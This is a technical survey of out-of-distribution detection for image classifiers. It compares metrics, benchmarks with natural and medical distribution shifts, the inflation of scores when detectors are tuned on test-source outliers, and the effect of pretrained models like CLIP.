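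The obvious metric would be the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones. This can mislead when a method also changes the classifier. A method that makes the classifier worse may add mistakes that are easy to catch, which raises the score. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Sort the $N$ test images from most to least confident, and let $e_i$ be 1 if the classifier gets the $i$-th image wrong and 0 otherwise. Then

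$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

The inner sum, divided by $n$, is the error rate if the system answers only the $n$ images it is most confident about. AURC averages that rate over every value of $n$, so lower is better. Suppose a classifier gets one of four images wrong. If the mistake ranks third in confidence, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 14.6%. If it ranks last, the AURC is 6.3%. A classifier that makes no mistakes has an AURC of zero, however it ranks the images.

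The choice of metric can change which method scores better. ConfidNet, a method that learns to estimate confidence, had beaten a softmax score averaged over random dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as measured by AUROC for detecting the classifier's errors. But the averaging also makes the classifier more accurate, and the averaged score did better on both datasets by AURC, which takes that accuracy into account.

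Jaeger and colleagues tested detectors from several fields on images with many kinds of change. Here are some of their results for a vision transformer, as AURC in percent. The outliers in the last column are CIFAR-10 images, and that test leaves out known images that the classifier got wrong.

| Score | Wildlife, new camera sites | Tissue, new hospital | Objects, new subtypes | CIFAR-100, corrupted | CIFAR-100, new classes |
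|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 7.1 | 6.3 | 10.5 | 6.9 | 23.8 |
| Maximum logit | 8.8 | 6.1 | 12.0 | 7.9 | 22.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 17.0 | 9.5 | 15.9 | 8.3 | 21.9 |

The Mahalanobis distance performed best on the new classes but worst on everything else. No method from the literature beat the simple softmax baselines over the full range of changes. OOD methods had an advantage mainly when the outliers came from a completely different dataset.

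Rounding may have put the softmax at a disadvantage in earlier comparisons, and it may account for part of a new score's apparent lead on a transformer. When a confident network's logits are far enough apart, the computer rounds the largest probability to exactly 1, so many images get the same score. With the usual 32-bit numbers, this happened to 82% of the transformer's CIFAR-10 predictions. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for catching its errors from 85.9% to 94.9%.

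ImageNet-OOD helps explain why the two kinds of test disagree. In its experiments, the maximum logit was 0.7 points better than the softmax at separating ImageNet from new classes, but 2.8 points worse when the task also included catching misclassified ImageNet photographs. The two scores ranked the new classes almost identically, but the maximum logit rated the misclassified photographs as more normal than the softmax did. This improves its result on a test for new classes, although it makes the classifier's mistakes harder to catch.

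### Real cameras and hospital scanners

Artificial blur and noise are easy to add to a benchmark, but they may not represent real changes well. Yu and colleagues tested ten ways of predicting a model's accuracy on new images without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. Most worked well on synthetic corruptions, but the methods generally failed on natural changes.

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) created the ImageNet-ES dataset by using a camera to produce real changes in images. In a dark room, they displayed 2,000 Tiny ImageNet pictures on a screen and took about 202,000 photographs of them, with the lights on or off and with different shutter speeds, apertures and sensor sensitivities. Aggressive augmentation of the training images, including AugMix, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4%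 but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%.

Detection scores for these photographs were spread over the whole range between normal images and outliers, so treating them all as normal or all as anomalous would produce many errors. Baek and colleagues then judged detectors by whether they accepted the images the classifier got right and rejected the rest. By this measure, softmax, ODIN and ReAct consistently beat ViM and ASH. ViM tended to accept photographs even under camera settings where the classifier got almost everything wrong. ViM was the best of the five when the outliers were new classes.

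People can't reliably judge which photographs the classifier can handle. Some of those it labelled best were so bright that a person would struggle to make out the object, while some it labelled worst looked clear. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 86.3% of the original pictures, 32.2% of those taken with automatic exposure, and 80.1% of those taken with the best manual settings. Baek and colleagues picked those settings using the test images, so the last figure is optimistic. Still, it suggests that a device might respond to an alarm by retaking the picture with different settings.

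Photographing a screen isn't quite the same as photographing an object, because the screen gives off its own light. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) explains that ImageNet-ES-Diverse, a 2025 successor, uses printed pictures under six kinds of lighting.

In hospitals, changes in equipment can matter as much as new diseases. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) assembled 14 medical datasets into three benchmarks and ran 24 post-hoc detectors on them. The changes in appearance include tissue slides from another scanner, surgical video obscured by smoke, and a different type of MRI scan. They found that the methods that did best on ordinary photographs were likely to do poorly on medical images.

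Gutbrod and colleagues also had to decide when a change in appearance is large enough to make an image an outlier. For a classifier trained on MRI scans, a CT scan of a patient with Alzheimer's disease does not strictly belong to a new class. But brain shrinkage is harder to see on CT, and they had little reason to trust the classifier on such images, so they counted the CT scans as near outliers.

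How well a detector works can depend on the task its underlying network was trained for. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) found that, on fetal ultrasound images whose quality had changed sharply, detectors did much better with a network trained to recognise the scanner than with one trained for the medical task. *CURE-OOD* (2026) divides the CT scans of 2,366 cancer patients by scanner and acquisition settings to test detection for models that predict survival. Survival time has no fixed list of classes, so out-of-distribution scans can't be defined as those from new classes.

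### The blurred dog

Researchers still disagree about what a detector should do with a blurred picture of a dog. There are three main positions, and they give different answers only in some cases:

| Image and classifier's answer | Flag new classes | Flag errors | Flag any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog, "dog" | accept | accept | accept |
| Clear dog, "cat" | accept | flag | accept |
| Blurred dog, "dog" | accept | accept | flag |
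| Blurred dog, "cat" | accept | flag | flag |
| Aeroplane, "cat" | flag | flag | flag |

Zhang and colleagues defend the first position. A person asked to sort dogs from cars wouldn't call a blurred dog unknown. More importantly, systems usually withhold an answer when the detector flags an input, so a detector that flags every blurred dog wastes the work of making the classifier robust to blur. Li and colleagues also complain that researchers often try to detect natural changes instead of building models that cope with them.

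The case for flagging errors is that a wrong answer does the same harm whatever caused it. On OpenOOD's shifted images, a perfect full-spectrum detector would let through roughly 33,000 wrong labels out of 50,000. It would meet the benchmark's requirements but badly serve a user who relied on it for safety.

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues for flagging changes in appearance because they can make a network unreliable. Wang and colleagues give the example of a system that is put into use at night, when all the objects are familiar but performance is likely to drop. They treat detecting such changes as a separate task with its own detector. Warning an operator that conditions have changed is useful, but rejecting individual images for this reason would discard every correct answer the network gives at night.

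Recent papers still differ on whether a detector should flag shifted images or accept them as normal. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treats images from ImageNet-C, ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-R as images to flag, and *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* does the same with ImageNet-R. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treats shifted images from ObjectNet as normal.

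When the goal is to prevent mistakes, the argument for flagging the classifier's errors seems the strongest, because it matches what the user wants. But a biologist searching for unrecorded species wants to see new classes, and flagging a badly lit photograph of a common bird would waste the biologist's time even if the classifier got it wrong.

The two goals need different benchmarks. If the aim is to find new classes, the organisers can label each image once and use the same labels for every network. They should count shifted images as normal and keep the outliers free of changes in appearance, as ImageNet-OOD tries to do. If the aim is to catch errors, the labels depend on which images the classifier gets wrong, so each network needs its own set, and the score has to cover the classifier and detector together. The organisers also have to choose how many clean, shifted and new images to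 include, which affects the result.

Either kind of benchmark can avoid the pooling problem by reporting results for each group of images separately. Gutbrod and colleagues recommend this for medical images, and MVTec AD 2 already does something similar by scoring its usual-lighting and mixed-lighting images separately.

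## 2018 to 2026: detectors fitted to known outliers meet new ones

Developers use example outliers to choose the settings or train the weights of many detectors, but they cannot collect in advance every outlier a detector will meet in use. If the examples come from the same collection as the test outliers, a high score may only mean that the detector has learned to recognise that collection.

### Settings chosen on the test outliers

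Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN's temperature and the size of its nudge to the pixels separately on images from each outlier dataset. They tried 10 temperatures and 21 nudge sizes and kept the pair that missed the fewest outliers.

They also tried choosing the settings on one outlier dataset and testing on the others. For one CIFAR-10 network, tuning on any of six of the seven datasets gave the same results, although two of the six were random noise. When they tuned on the seventh, cropped LSUN pictures, they turned the nudge off. ODIN then missed 14.9% of the resized Tiny ImageNet pictures instead of 7.5%, but the softmax baseline missed 40.7%. So most of ODIN's advantage on this network didn't depend on tuning with the test dataset. But the datasets weren't very different from each other, and two of them shared the resizing noise that Tack and colleagues later found.

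The Mahalanobis detector has more parameters to fit. It combines distances from several layers of the network, and Lee and colleagues trained a weight for each layer on images from the same outlier dataset used for testing. They acknowledged that a user might not have such images, so they repeated the experiment using adversarial images instead, which are known images altered slightly to fool the classifier. The table shows AUROC for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100.

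| Test outliers | Softmax | ODIN, tuned on test source | ODIN, tuned on adversarial images | Mahalanobis, tuned on test source | Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 79.5 | 93.9 | 72.0 | 98.4 | 84.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 77.2 | 87.6 | 83.6 | 98.2 | 87.9 |
| LSUN | 75.8 | 85.6 | 81.9 | 98.2 | 82.3 |

The Mahalanobis detector stayed ahead of ODIN, but on LSUN its lead shrank from 12.6 points to 0.4. ODIN fell below the softmax baseline on house numbers. Scores dropped much less with CIFAR-10 as the known data, where the Mahalanobis detector on the same kind of network lost at most 3.6 points. Adversarial images are a poor substitute for real outliers, so these drops probably overstate how much the test source raised the original scores.

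Access to outliers can change which of two detectors looks better. Tajwar and colleagues compared POD with the Mahalanobis distance using a tenth of the training data. POD, which they never tuned on outliers, won on 10 of 16 dataset pairs, but the Mahalanobis distance won on 10 of the 16 when they tuned it on outliers.

### Testing on a third dataset

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed OD-test, which uses three datasets. The first contains the known images, the second contains outliers that the detector may use to set its threshold, settings or weights, and the third contains new outliers for the test. The score is the detector's accuracy on known images and new outliers, weighted equally, so guessing gets 50%.

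They used six known datasets, from handwritten digits to larger photographs, and paired each with seven or eight outlier sets, including two kinds of noise. A known dataset with eight outlier sets gives 8 × 7 = 56 ways to pick one outlier set for tuning and another for testing. The six known datasets together gave 308 combinations, compared with 46 pairs for the usual two-dataset test.

The method that fitted the tuning outliers most directly was a network trained to tell them from the known images. It was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its average accuracy on a third was 68%. In general, the more freedom a method had to fit the tuning outliers, the more the two-dataset test overestimated its accuracy. ODIN, which has only a threshold and two settings to choose, did best on the larger images, but its average accuracy there was still below 80%.

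A nearest-neighbour search on raw pixels beat the softmax baseline on average, though it was close to chance on larger images. Most methods did much worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The images in both are the same size, so the variety of the known data also matters. The softmax baseline and ODIN worked better on average with VGG-16 networks than with ResNet-50s, which usually classify images more accurately.

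These accuracy figures aren't comparable with AUROC, because they also depend on whether the threshold works for the new outliers. Suppose a classifier is about 95% confident on known images and 20% confident on noise. A threshold of 50% separates them perfectly. If photographs of unknown animals then get 70% confidence, they would all pass as normal, and accuracy would be 50% even though the AUROC could be 100%. Shafaei and colleagues included noise among the tuning outliers, so mistakes of this kind may have lowered their averages. It's fair to count these mistakes, since a deployed detector needs a threshold, but a low accuracy doesn't prove that the score ranks images badly.

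*Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) retested ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, choosing their settings on one outlier dataset and averaging their scores over the rest. It compared them with a method that has no settings to choose.

### Where outlier exposure helps

Outlier exposure uses example outliers to adjust the whole network, not just a few settings. This table compares it with the softmax baseline in Zhang and colleagues' OpenOOD v1.5 results (AUROC, in percent).

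| Known data | Near: baseline | Near: outlier exposure | Far: baseline | Far: outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 | 94.82 | 90.73 | 96.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 | 88.30 | 77.76 | 81.41 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 | 84.84 | 90.13 | 89.02 |

On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure had the best score of any method on near outliers, seven points above the maximum logit. It had no such lead on far outliers, where two methods that don't train on outliers, relative Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours, scored 82.92% and 82.40%.

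Zhang and colleagues attribute this to similarity between the training and test outliers. The training outliers for CIFAR-100 come from ImageNet, as does Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near test sets. Their classes differ, but their photographs come from the same collection, and CIFAR-100's do not. A network could therefore score well on Tiny ImageNet partly by learning to recognize shrunken ImageNet pictures. If AUROC did not change on CIFAR-10, the other near set, then it rose by 16 points on Tiny ImageNet.

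The ImageNet-200 results fit this explanation. The known images there also come from ImageNet, so a network can't distinguish the outliers by their ImageNet look, and outlier exposure gained only 1.5 points on near outliers. The CIFAR-10 results fit less well, because outlier exposure also gained more than five points on far outliers such as digits and textures. Outlier exposure can therefore teach a network something more general, at least when there are only ten known classes.

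Wang and colleagues found that outlier exposure's advantage disappeared on most of their larger benchmarks. Outlier exposure raised the maximum logit's average AUROC from 94.4% to 98.6% when CIFAR-10 was the known data and 300,000 random images were the training outliers. They then tested ImageNet and three collections with very similar classes (birds, cars and aircraft). They tried training outliers from Places, a collection of scenes, and from YFCC15M, about 15 million photographs from Flickr. The scores below are for the harder group of unknown classes in each collection.

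| Known data | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure with Places | Outlier exposure with YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.1 | 75.6 | 72.6 |
| Birds | 79.3 | 73.8 | 70.3 |
| Cars | 82.2 | 78.7 | 71.3 |
| Aircraft | 82.6 | 79.2 | 66.6 |

Outlier exposure made detection worse in seven of these eight cases. A likely reason is that photographs of scenes or everyday life have little in common with an unfamiliar species of bird. The size of the benchmark probably isn't the main reason, since the bird collection has only 200 classes, far fewer than ImageNet.

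To test this, Wang and colleagues measured how far each test outlier lay from its $K$ closest training outliers in the network's feature space:

$$\text{Dist} = \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d\big(z_i,\, z_{i,k}^{\text{train}}\big)$$

Here $z_i$ is the feature vector of test outlier $i$, and $z_{i,k}^{\text{train}}$ is that of its $k$-th closest training outlier. Detection got worse as this distance grew in both the small and the large benchmarks. More images didn't make up for poor similarity. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, YFCC15M did no better than the 300,000 random images.

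The method works best when the developer can predict roughly what the outliers will look like, but a detector of unknown objects is most useful when nobody can. The road detectors that train on pasted objects have the same problem.

### Measuring what comes from seeing the dataset

In October 2026, Lee and Kang measured how much of a fitted detector's score comes from having seen the test dataset. They split each outlier dataset $t$ in half. In the usual procedure, they fit a detector to known images and the first half of $t$, then measure its AUROC on the second half, $w(t)$. In the hold-out procedure, they fit the same kind of detector to all the other outlier datasets and test it on exactly the same images, which gives $h(t)$. The inflation is the average difference over the set $T$ of outlier datasets:

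$$I = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\big(w(t) - h(t)\big)$$

They ran this on 11 public ImageNet networks with five outlier datasets, and on six architectures they trained on CIFAR-100, with six outlier datasets. None of the fits changed the underlying classifier.

They needed a starting point with nothing to tune, so they devised a score called VarRatio. Let $d_c$ be the squared Mahalanobis distance from an image's features to the centre of class $c$. Then

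$$S_{\text{VarRatio}}(x) = \log \min_c d_c(x) - \log \text{Var}_c\, d_c(x)$$

A typical known image is close to one class and far from most others, so its smallest distance is low and its distances vary a lot. An image about equally far from every class gets a high score.

The table shows AUROC under the usual procedure and under the hold-out procedure. The "13 measures" include the distance to the nearest class, the energy and the gap between the top two logits.

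| What the developer fits | ImageNet: reported | ImageNet: held out | CIFAR-100: reported | CIFAR-100: held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant, on OpenOOD's validation set | 89.40 | 89.41 | 80.74 | 80.73 |
| One constant, on the test source | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| Linear fit to 13 measures | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
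| Neural network on 13 measures | 93.37 | 89.84 | 87.62 | 79.77 |
| Linear fit to all features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |
| Neural network on all features | 99.08 | 91.41 | 94.21 | 74.54 |

Under the usual procedure, the linear fit to all features beats VarRatio by 9.8 points on ImageNet, but its lead falls to 2.5 points on a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, it leads by 13.7 points under the usual procedure but trails by 6.1 on a new dataset. The effect is larger at a fixed threshold. When the detector is set to accept 95% of known images, the linear fit misses 5% of ImageNet outliers under the usual procedure and 35% on a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, it misses 26% and 80%, respectively.

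The reported ImageNet average of 98.91% over five datasets is also suspiciously high. Even with perfect scores on the other four datasets, it requires at least 94.5% on SSB-hard. But SSB-hard contains some known objects, and a detector that recognises them can score at most about 79%. The fitted detector was therefore probably flagging many pictures of known objects because they came from SSB-hard.

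### Learning a dataset instead of novelty

Suppose a classifier is trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and its developer fits a detector using pictures of the sea as outliers. The classifier scores most of these pictures as slightly similar to ships, so the detector can learn to flag anything that is somewhat close to "ship" but not close enough. This rule works equally well on the pictures used for fitting and on held-out pictures of the sea, but it doesn't help detect wolves, which resemble dogs.

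Testing on held-out images can reveal that a detector has memorised individual pictures. But held-out images have the same subjects, style and processing as the pictures used to fit the detector, so only outliers from another source can reveal that it relies on those features.

Lee and Kang tested whether the identity of the nearby classes matters. One linear fit used the distances to all the classes in a fixed order, so each distance was tied to a particular class, such as "ship". Another used the same distances sorted by size, which showed how near the closest class was, how near the next was, and so on, but not which classes they were. Inflation was 8.3 points with the class order and 3.1 without it on ImageNet, and 16.8 and 6.8 on CIFAR-100. It was higher with the class order on all 17 networks.

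The number of weights mattered much less. Lee and Kang kept the same 13 measures on ImageNet but increased the number of fitted weights from 13 to about 540,000. The reported AUROC rose from 92.1% to 93.4%, while the held-out AUROC fell from 90.2% to 89.8%.

For a linear fit, there is a simple formula for the loss. Let $\Delta_t$ be the average shift in features from known images to outlier dataset $t$, measured relative to the features' normal spread. A detector fitted to $t$ looks along $\Delta_t$ itself. A detector fitted to the other datasets looks along their average shift, which makes an angle $\theta_t$ with $\Delta_t$, so it picks up only the part of $\Delta_t$ that lies in that direction. The loss of separation is

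$$\lVert \Delta_t \rVert \,(1 - \cos\theta_t)$$

For a shift of length 2, an angle of 45° reduces the separation from 2 to 1.41 and AUROC from 92% to 84%. At 90° the detector is no better than chance. The cosine averaged 0.91 for inputs that don't indicate which class is near and 0.42 for inputs that do.

A developer can compute both parts of the formula from the data used for fitting. Across 274 combinations of input and ImageNet network, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured loss, but the measured loss ranged from three quarters to five thirds of the predicted loss. The formula assumes that known images and outliers have the same spread, and it strictly applies only to linear fits.

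### Which tuning is sound

Choosing a detector's settings on images from the same source as the test images is unsound, even if the images are different. A single constant chosen this way inflated scores by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100, which is enough to change the ranking of closely matched detectors.

Choosing one constant on a separate validation set seems safe. Lee and Kang found practically no inflation, even though each validation set came from the same source as one of the test sets, which should if anything have increased it. The constant also helped little, leaving the detector within 0.3 points of VarRatio on both benchmarks. It doesn't carry over well between networks either. The best values for two ResNet-50s that differ only in training recipe were about a factor of ten apart.

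Fitting many weights to outliers can still be worthwhile, as the 2.5 points on ImageNet show, but the developer has to hold out whole datasets to check. Using a wider range of outliers helps. With the class distances in their fixed order, Lee and Kang's held-out AUROC on ImageNet rose from 84.8% with one outlier dataset to 90.1% with four. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 67.0% with one to 76.1% with five, which was still below VarRatio. Inflation was still falling when they ran out of datasets, so they couldn't tell how many datasets would be enough.

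It would be better to choose the constant without any outliers. Lee and Kang tried this by retraining the classifier on some of its own classes and treating the others as outliers. On CIFAR-100 this did worse than VarRatio, and the chosen value varied by a factor of ten depending on which classes they left out.

Their evidence comes from two benchmarks and two kinds of fit. They didn't retest outlier exposure or the layer weights of the original Mahalanobis detector. The layer weights use only the distance to the nearest class in each layer, not which class it is, so their inflation may be moderate. Outlier exposure can change every feature in the network, so it can fit a particular dataset more closely.

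It can still make sense to fit a detector to outliers that its users expect to see. A factory that keeps getting the same kind of scratch should train its detector on pictures of that scratch and test it on held-out pictures of the same kind. But the score doesn't measure how well the detector will find a kind of defect the factory has never had before.

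## 2021 to 2026: pretrained models and the case against classifier-based detection

Most classifiers in the early CIFAR tests were trained only on their known classes. By 2021, researchers could start from networks pretrained on far larger collections, and scores on hard outliers rose sharply. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) took a ViT pretrained on labelled images from ImageNet-21K, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100, and used CIFAR-10 as the outliers. The best published AUROC on this near-OOD test had been about 85%. The paper's best network reached 96.2% with the Mahalanobis distance and 92.1% with the plain softmax.

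They also sorted the images by eye and got about 96%, though they only had to remember the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Pretraining helped some networks less than others, and a ResNet-50 pretrained on the same collection reached only 81.7%. Labels also seemed to matter, since a ViT pretrained without labels reached 88.8%, compared with 93.1% for one pretrained with them. The researchers stopped training the labelled one early so that both would have about the same CIFAR-100 accuracy.

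Fort and colleagues then gave the detector some example outliers. One image per CIFAR-10 class raised AUROC to 98.7%, and ten per class raised it to 99.5%. These examples came from the same collection as the test outliers, so the scores may be inflated by the effect that Lee and Kang later measured.

Names alone also helped. CLIP is a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. It can classify a picture by comparing it with written labels, without any training on the task, which researchers call zero-shot classification. Fort and colleagues' method gives CLIP the names of both the known and the outlier classes, applies the softmax to all of them, and adds up the probabilities of the known ones:

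$$S_{\text{names}}(x) = -\sum_{k \in \text{known}} p_k(x)$$

Given only the CIFAR-100 class names, CLIP had an AUROC of 69.5%. Adding the ten CIFAR-10 class names raised it to 94.7%. When the outliers were house numbers, adding the word "number" raised it from 93.1% to 99.7%. This works well for users who can guess what kinds of outliers will appear.

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues compared the pretrained networks CLIP and DINOv2 with an ordinary ViT of the same size on ImageNet. They used CLIP zero-shot and added a linear classifier trained on ImageNet to DINOv2. CLIP was much better than the ordinary ViT on far outliers, even when the normal images included shifted ones, but its results on near outliers were mixed. DINOv2 was better than the ordinary ViT in every test. Zhang and colleagues thought it too early to judge CLIP, since most detectors didn't work with it and the only one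 designed for it amounted to the softmax baseline.

### Classes the network has already seen

ImageNet-21K contains labelled pictures of dogs, trucks and ships, so Fort and colleagues' network had already trained on some of the "unseen" CIFAR-10 classes. Their results don't show how much of the gain came from this overlap and how much from better features in general.

Their experiment on bacterial DNA is cleaner because the pretraining data excluded the test outliers. The known data were ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the outliers were 60 classes discovered after 2016. They pretrained a transformer to fill in hidden letters of DNA sequences, which raised AUROC from 64.8% for an older network to 77.5%. The pretraining data did include other unfamiliar bacteria, discovered between 2011 and 2016. The gain can't come from having seen the test classes, though the change of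 architecture may explain part of it.

It is hard to know which classes are new to a model trained on much of the web. *OODBench* (2026) argues that defining out-of-distribution data by unseen categories no longer works for such models, and that even very rare categories may not be new to them. The test images may also have leaked into the training data. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, deliberately trained open models on popular benchmarks and found that existing methods for detecting such leaks failed or gave inconsistent results.

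One answer is to define outliers by the task. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, an apple is an outlier for a CIFAR-10 classifier because "apple" isn't one of its ten labels, even if the pretraining data contained many apples. This suits a wildlife app that has to reject any species not on its list. But a good score shows that the system can recognise things outside the list, and may be only weak evidence of how it would handle a species that nobody has photographed.

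Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, define the boundary separately for each model. They pair each image $x$ with the name of a concept $a$, and count the concept as recognised by model $m$ if the similarity between the two passes that model's own threshold:

$$R_m(x,a) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ s_m(x,a) > \tau_m, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

Pairs that fail are out-of-distribution for that model. The threshold $\tau_m$ is based on 2,000 ordinary pictures of digits, pets and common objects. Each picture's score is its highest similarity to any of 553 concept names, and $\tau_m$ is the 1,901st smallest score, so about 5% of such pictures would pass by accident.

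Luo and colleagues' benchmark, OODConceptBench, has 30,752 images of things such as fictional objects, unusual textures and culturally specific items, of which 14,285 form a harder subset. They tested 37 models released between 2021 and 2025 that match images with text, as CLIP does. The best recognised 79.8% of the full set and 59.6% of the hard subset. Average recognition on the hard subset was 48.4% for models from 2022 and 52.4% for those from 2025. They conclude that later models aren't necessarily better, but their 2025 group consists of four versions of one model, SigLIP2, so it is weak evidence about progress in general.

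The hard subset may also contain wrong labels. The team used one CLIP model to select images with low similarity to their assigned concept, and mislabelled search results would also have low similarity. Web search images make up 48% of the full set and 62% of the hard subset, which is consistent with mislabelling, though real photographs may also be harder than generated ones.

Recognising a concept and detecting it as an outlier turned out to be quite different tasks. When Luo and colleagues ran an ordinary detection test with pet breeds as the known classes, the pictures that were harder to name were no harder to detect as something other than a pet. AUROC was 83.0% on the full set and 83.1% on the hard subset.

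Newer CLIP detectors are designed to gain the benefit of outlier names without knowing the outliers. NegLabel (2024) adds negative labels for things outside the known classes, and InterNeg (2026) chooses those labels differently. Test designers could copy the bacteria experiment by using as outliers only things discovered or invented after a model's training data ends. They would need to know the cutoff date and keep replacing the test.

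### Training methods change which detector wins

Krumpl and colleagues had shown that detectors that work well with one ImageNet training recipe can fail with another. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier looked for a pattern in these changes in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025). They tested 22 scores on a VGG-13 convolutional network trained in three ways and on fine-tuned ViTs.

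Scores based on the softmax probabilities were best at catching mistakes on familiar images with both architectures. On VGG-13, the energy score and the maximum logit did best on near outliers, while scores that use the geometry of the features did better on more distant ones. On the ViTs, the best scores were mostly those that measure how poorly a few main directions of the training features reconstruct an image's features.

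They linked these differences to neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained classifier to squeeze each class's features towards a single point and spread those points out evenly. VGG-13 showed much stronger collapse than the ViTs. They used eight measures of collapse, computed from the training data alone, to predict a shortlist of good scores for a network. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 and then applied it to ResNet-18.

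They judged each shortlist by its regret, meaning how far the best score on it fell short of the best of all 22. Compared with always using the strongest single score, the shortlists cut average regret by 55% on near outliers and 80% on far ones. Much of this gain comes from including several scores instead of one. On near outliers, regret was 2.08 for the single score, 1.46 for a random shortlist, and 0.93 for a predicted shortlist of the same size. A user would still have to pick one of the roughly eight scores on the shortlist. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned ViTs, random shortlists did about as well as predicted ones, so the method seems to work only between closely related convolutional networks.

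Mistakes in the training labels can also damage detection without hurting accuracy much. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven training methods designed to cope with wrong labels. The table shows six of them on CIFAR-100 with 50% label noise, using the energy score for detection. It omits the seventh, which was much less accurate.

| Training method | Accuracy | Near AUROC | Far AUROC |
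|---|---|---|---|
| ProMix | 79.3 | 76.1 | 63.9 |
| UNICON | 77.6 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| PSSCL | 77.0 | 77.4 | 73.2 |
| DivideMix | 75.6 | 76.8 | 60.4 |
| LongReMix | 75.5 | 76.2 | 72.5 |
| RRL | 74.6 | 47.8 | 56.6 |

On near outliers, five of the six methods score within two points of each other, and the wide range is due to RRL alone. The results on far outliers support the general claim better, because ProMix was the most accurate method but scored 12 points below UNICON at detecting them.

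Mao and colleagues attribute the damage to familiar images that the network misclassifies with low confidence, because these score much the same as outliers. For DivideMix, the AUROC for separating misclassified familiar images from outliers fell from about 71% with clean labels to about 50% with noisy ones, even though the network made fewer mistakes.

Results were mixed when the label errors occurred naturally. RRL had the best accuracy and the best detection on a set of food photographs. All the results come from single runs, and one table looks unreliable because five of six methods have exactly the same AUROC under two different sets of human labels for CIFAR-10, although their accuracies differ.

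### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li and colleagues argue that no change of score or training recipe will fix detectors built on a classifier, because the classifier is trained for a different goal.

Their first premise is that a classifier learns only what helps to separate its known classes, so one trained on cats and dogs can confidently mislabel an aeroplane. They trained a ResNet-18 on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it labelled 95% of test images correctly. When they then showed it dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7% at detecting the dogs, barely better than chance.

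The second premise is that the usual scores don't measure whether an image comes from a different distribution. Distance scores measure how far the image's features are from the training features, and uncertainty scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to choose. A photograph of two known objects can therefore get a high uncertainty score even though nothing in it is new. Li and colleagues found an AUROC of only about 60% for separating ImageNet photographs that fit several labels from the new classes in ImageNet-OOD.

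The opposite mistake, accepting outliers as normal, is also common. Across 14 ImageNet networks, uncertainty scores set to accept 95% of normal images also accepted more than 60% of outliers on average. In one of the paper's examples, the scores couldn't separate the "striped" pictures in the Textures dataset from ImageNet photographs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bitterwolf and colleagues had found that many of those pictures show zebras, which are an ImageNet class.

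A better scoring formula therefore can't remove some errors. If an outlier $x$ and a normal image $x'$ have the same features, $h(x) = h(x')$, they also have the same logits, so any score computed from the features or logits will be the same for both.

To estimate how common such errors are, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of both normal images and outliers. Unlike an ordinary detector, it can learn what separates the two groups. They tested it on held-out images, using four networks trained on ImageNet. On the harder outlier sets, even the oracle couldn't separate the two groups cleanly.

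They also tested how much the Mahalanobis distance suffers from irrelevant features. They reduced the features to between 32 and 256 main directions, found from the normal images and outliers together, and kept the number that gave the best AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average. If $A_{\text{Maha}}$, $A_{\text{select}}$ and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ are the AUROCs of the ordinary distance, the distance with selected features and the oracle, the ordinary distance's error splits into three parts:

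$$1 - A_{\text{Maha}} = \underbrace{(1 - A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{select}} - A_{\text{Maha}})}_{\text{irrelevant features}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{select}})}_{\text{other}}$$

For the ViTs, the "other" part was close to zero.

Irrelevant features can make outliers much harder to detect. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, and outliers differ from normal images only in the first, by three standard deviations. A distance computed from that feature alone would have an AUROC of about 97%, but one computed from all 100 would have an AUROC of about 67%, because random variation in the other 99 hides the difference.

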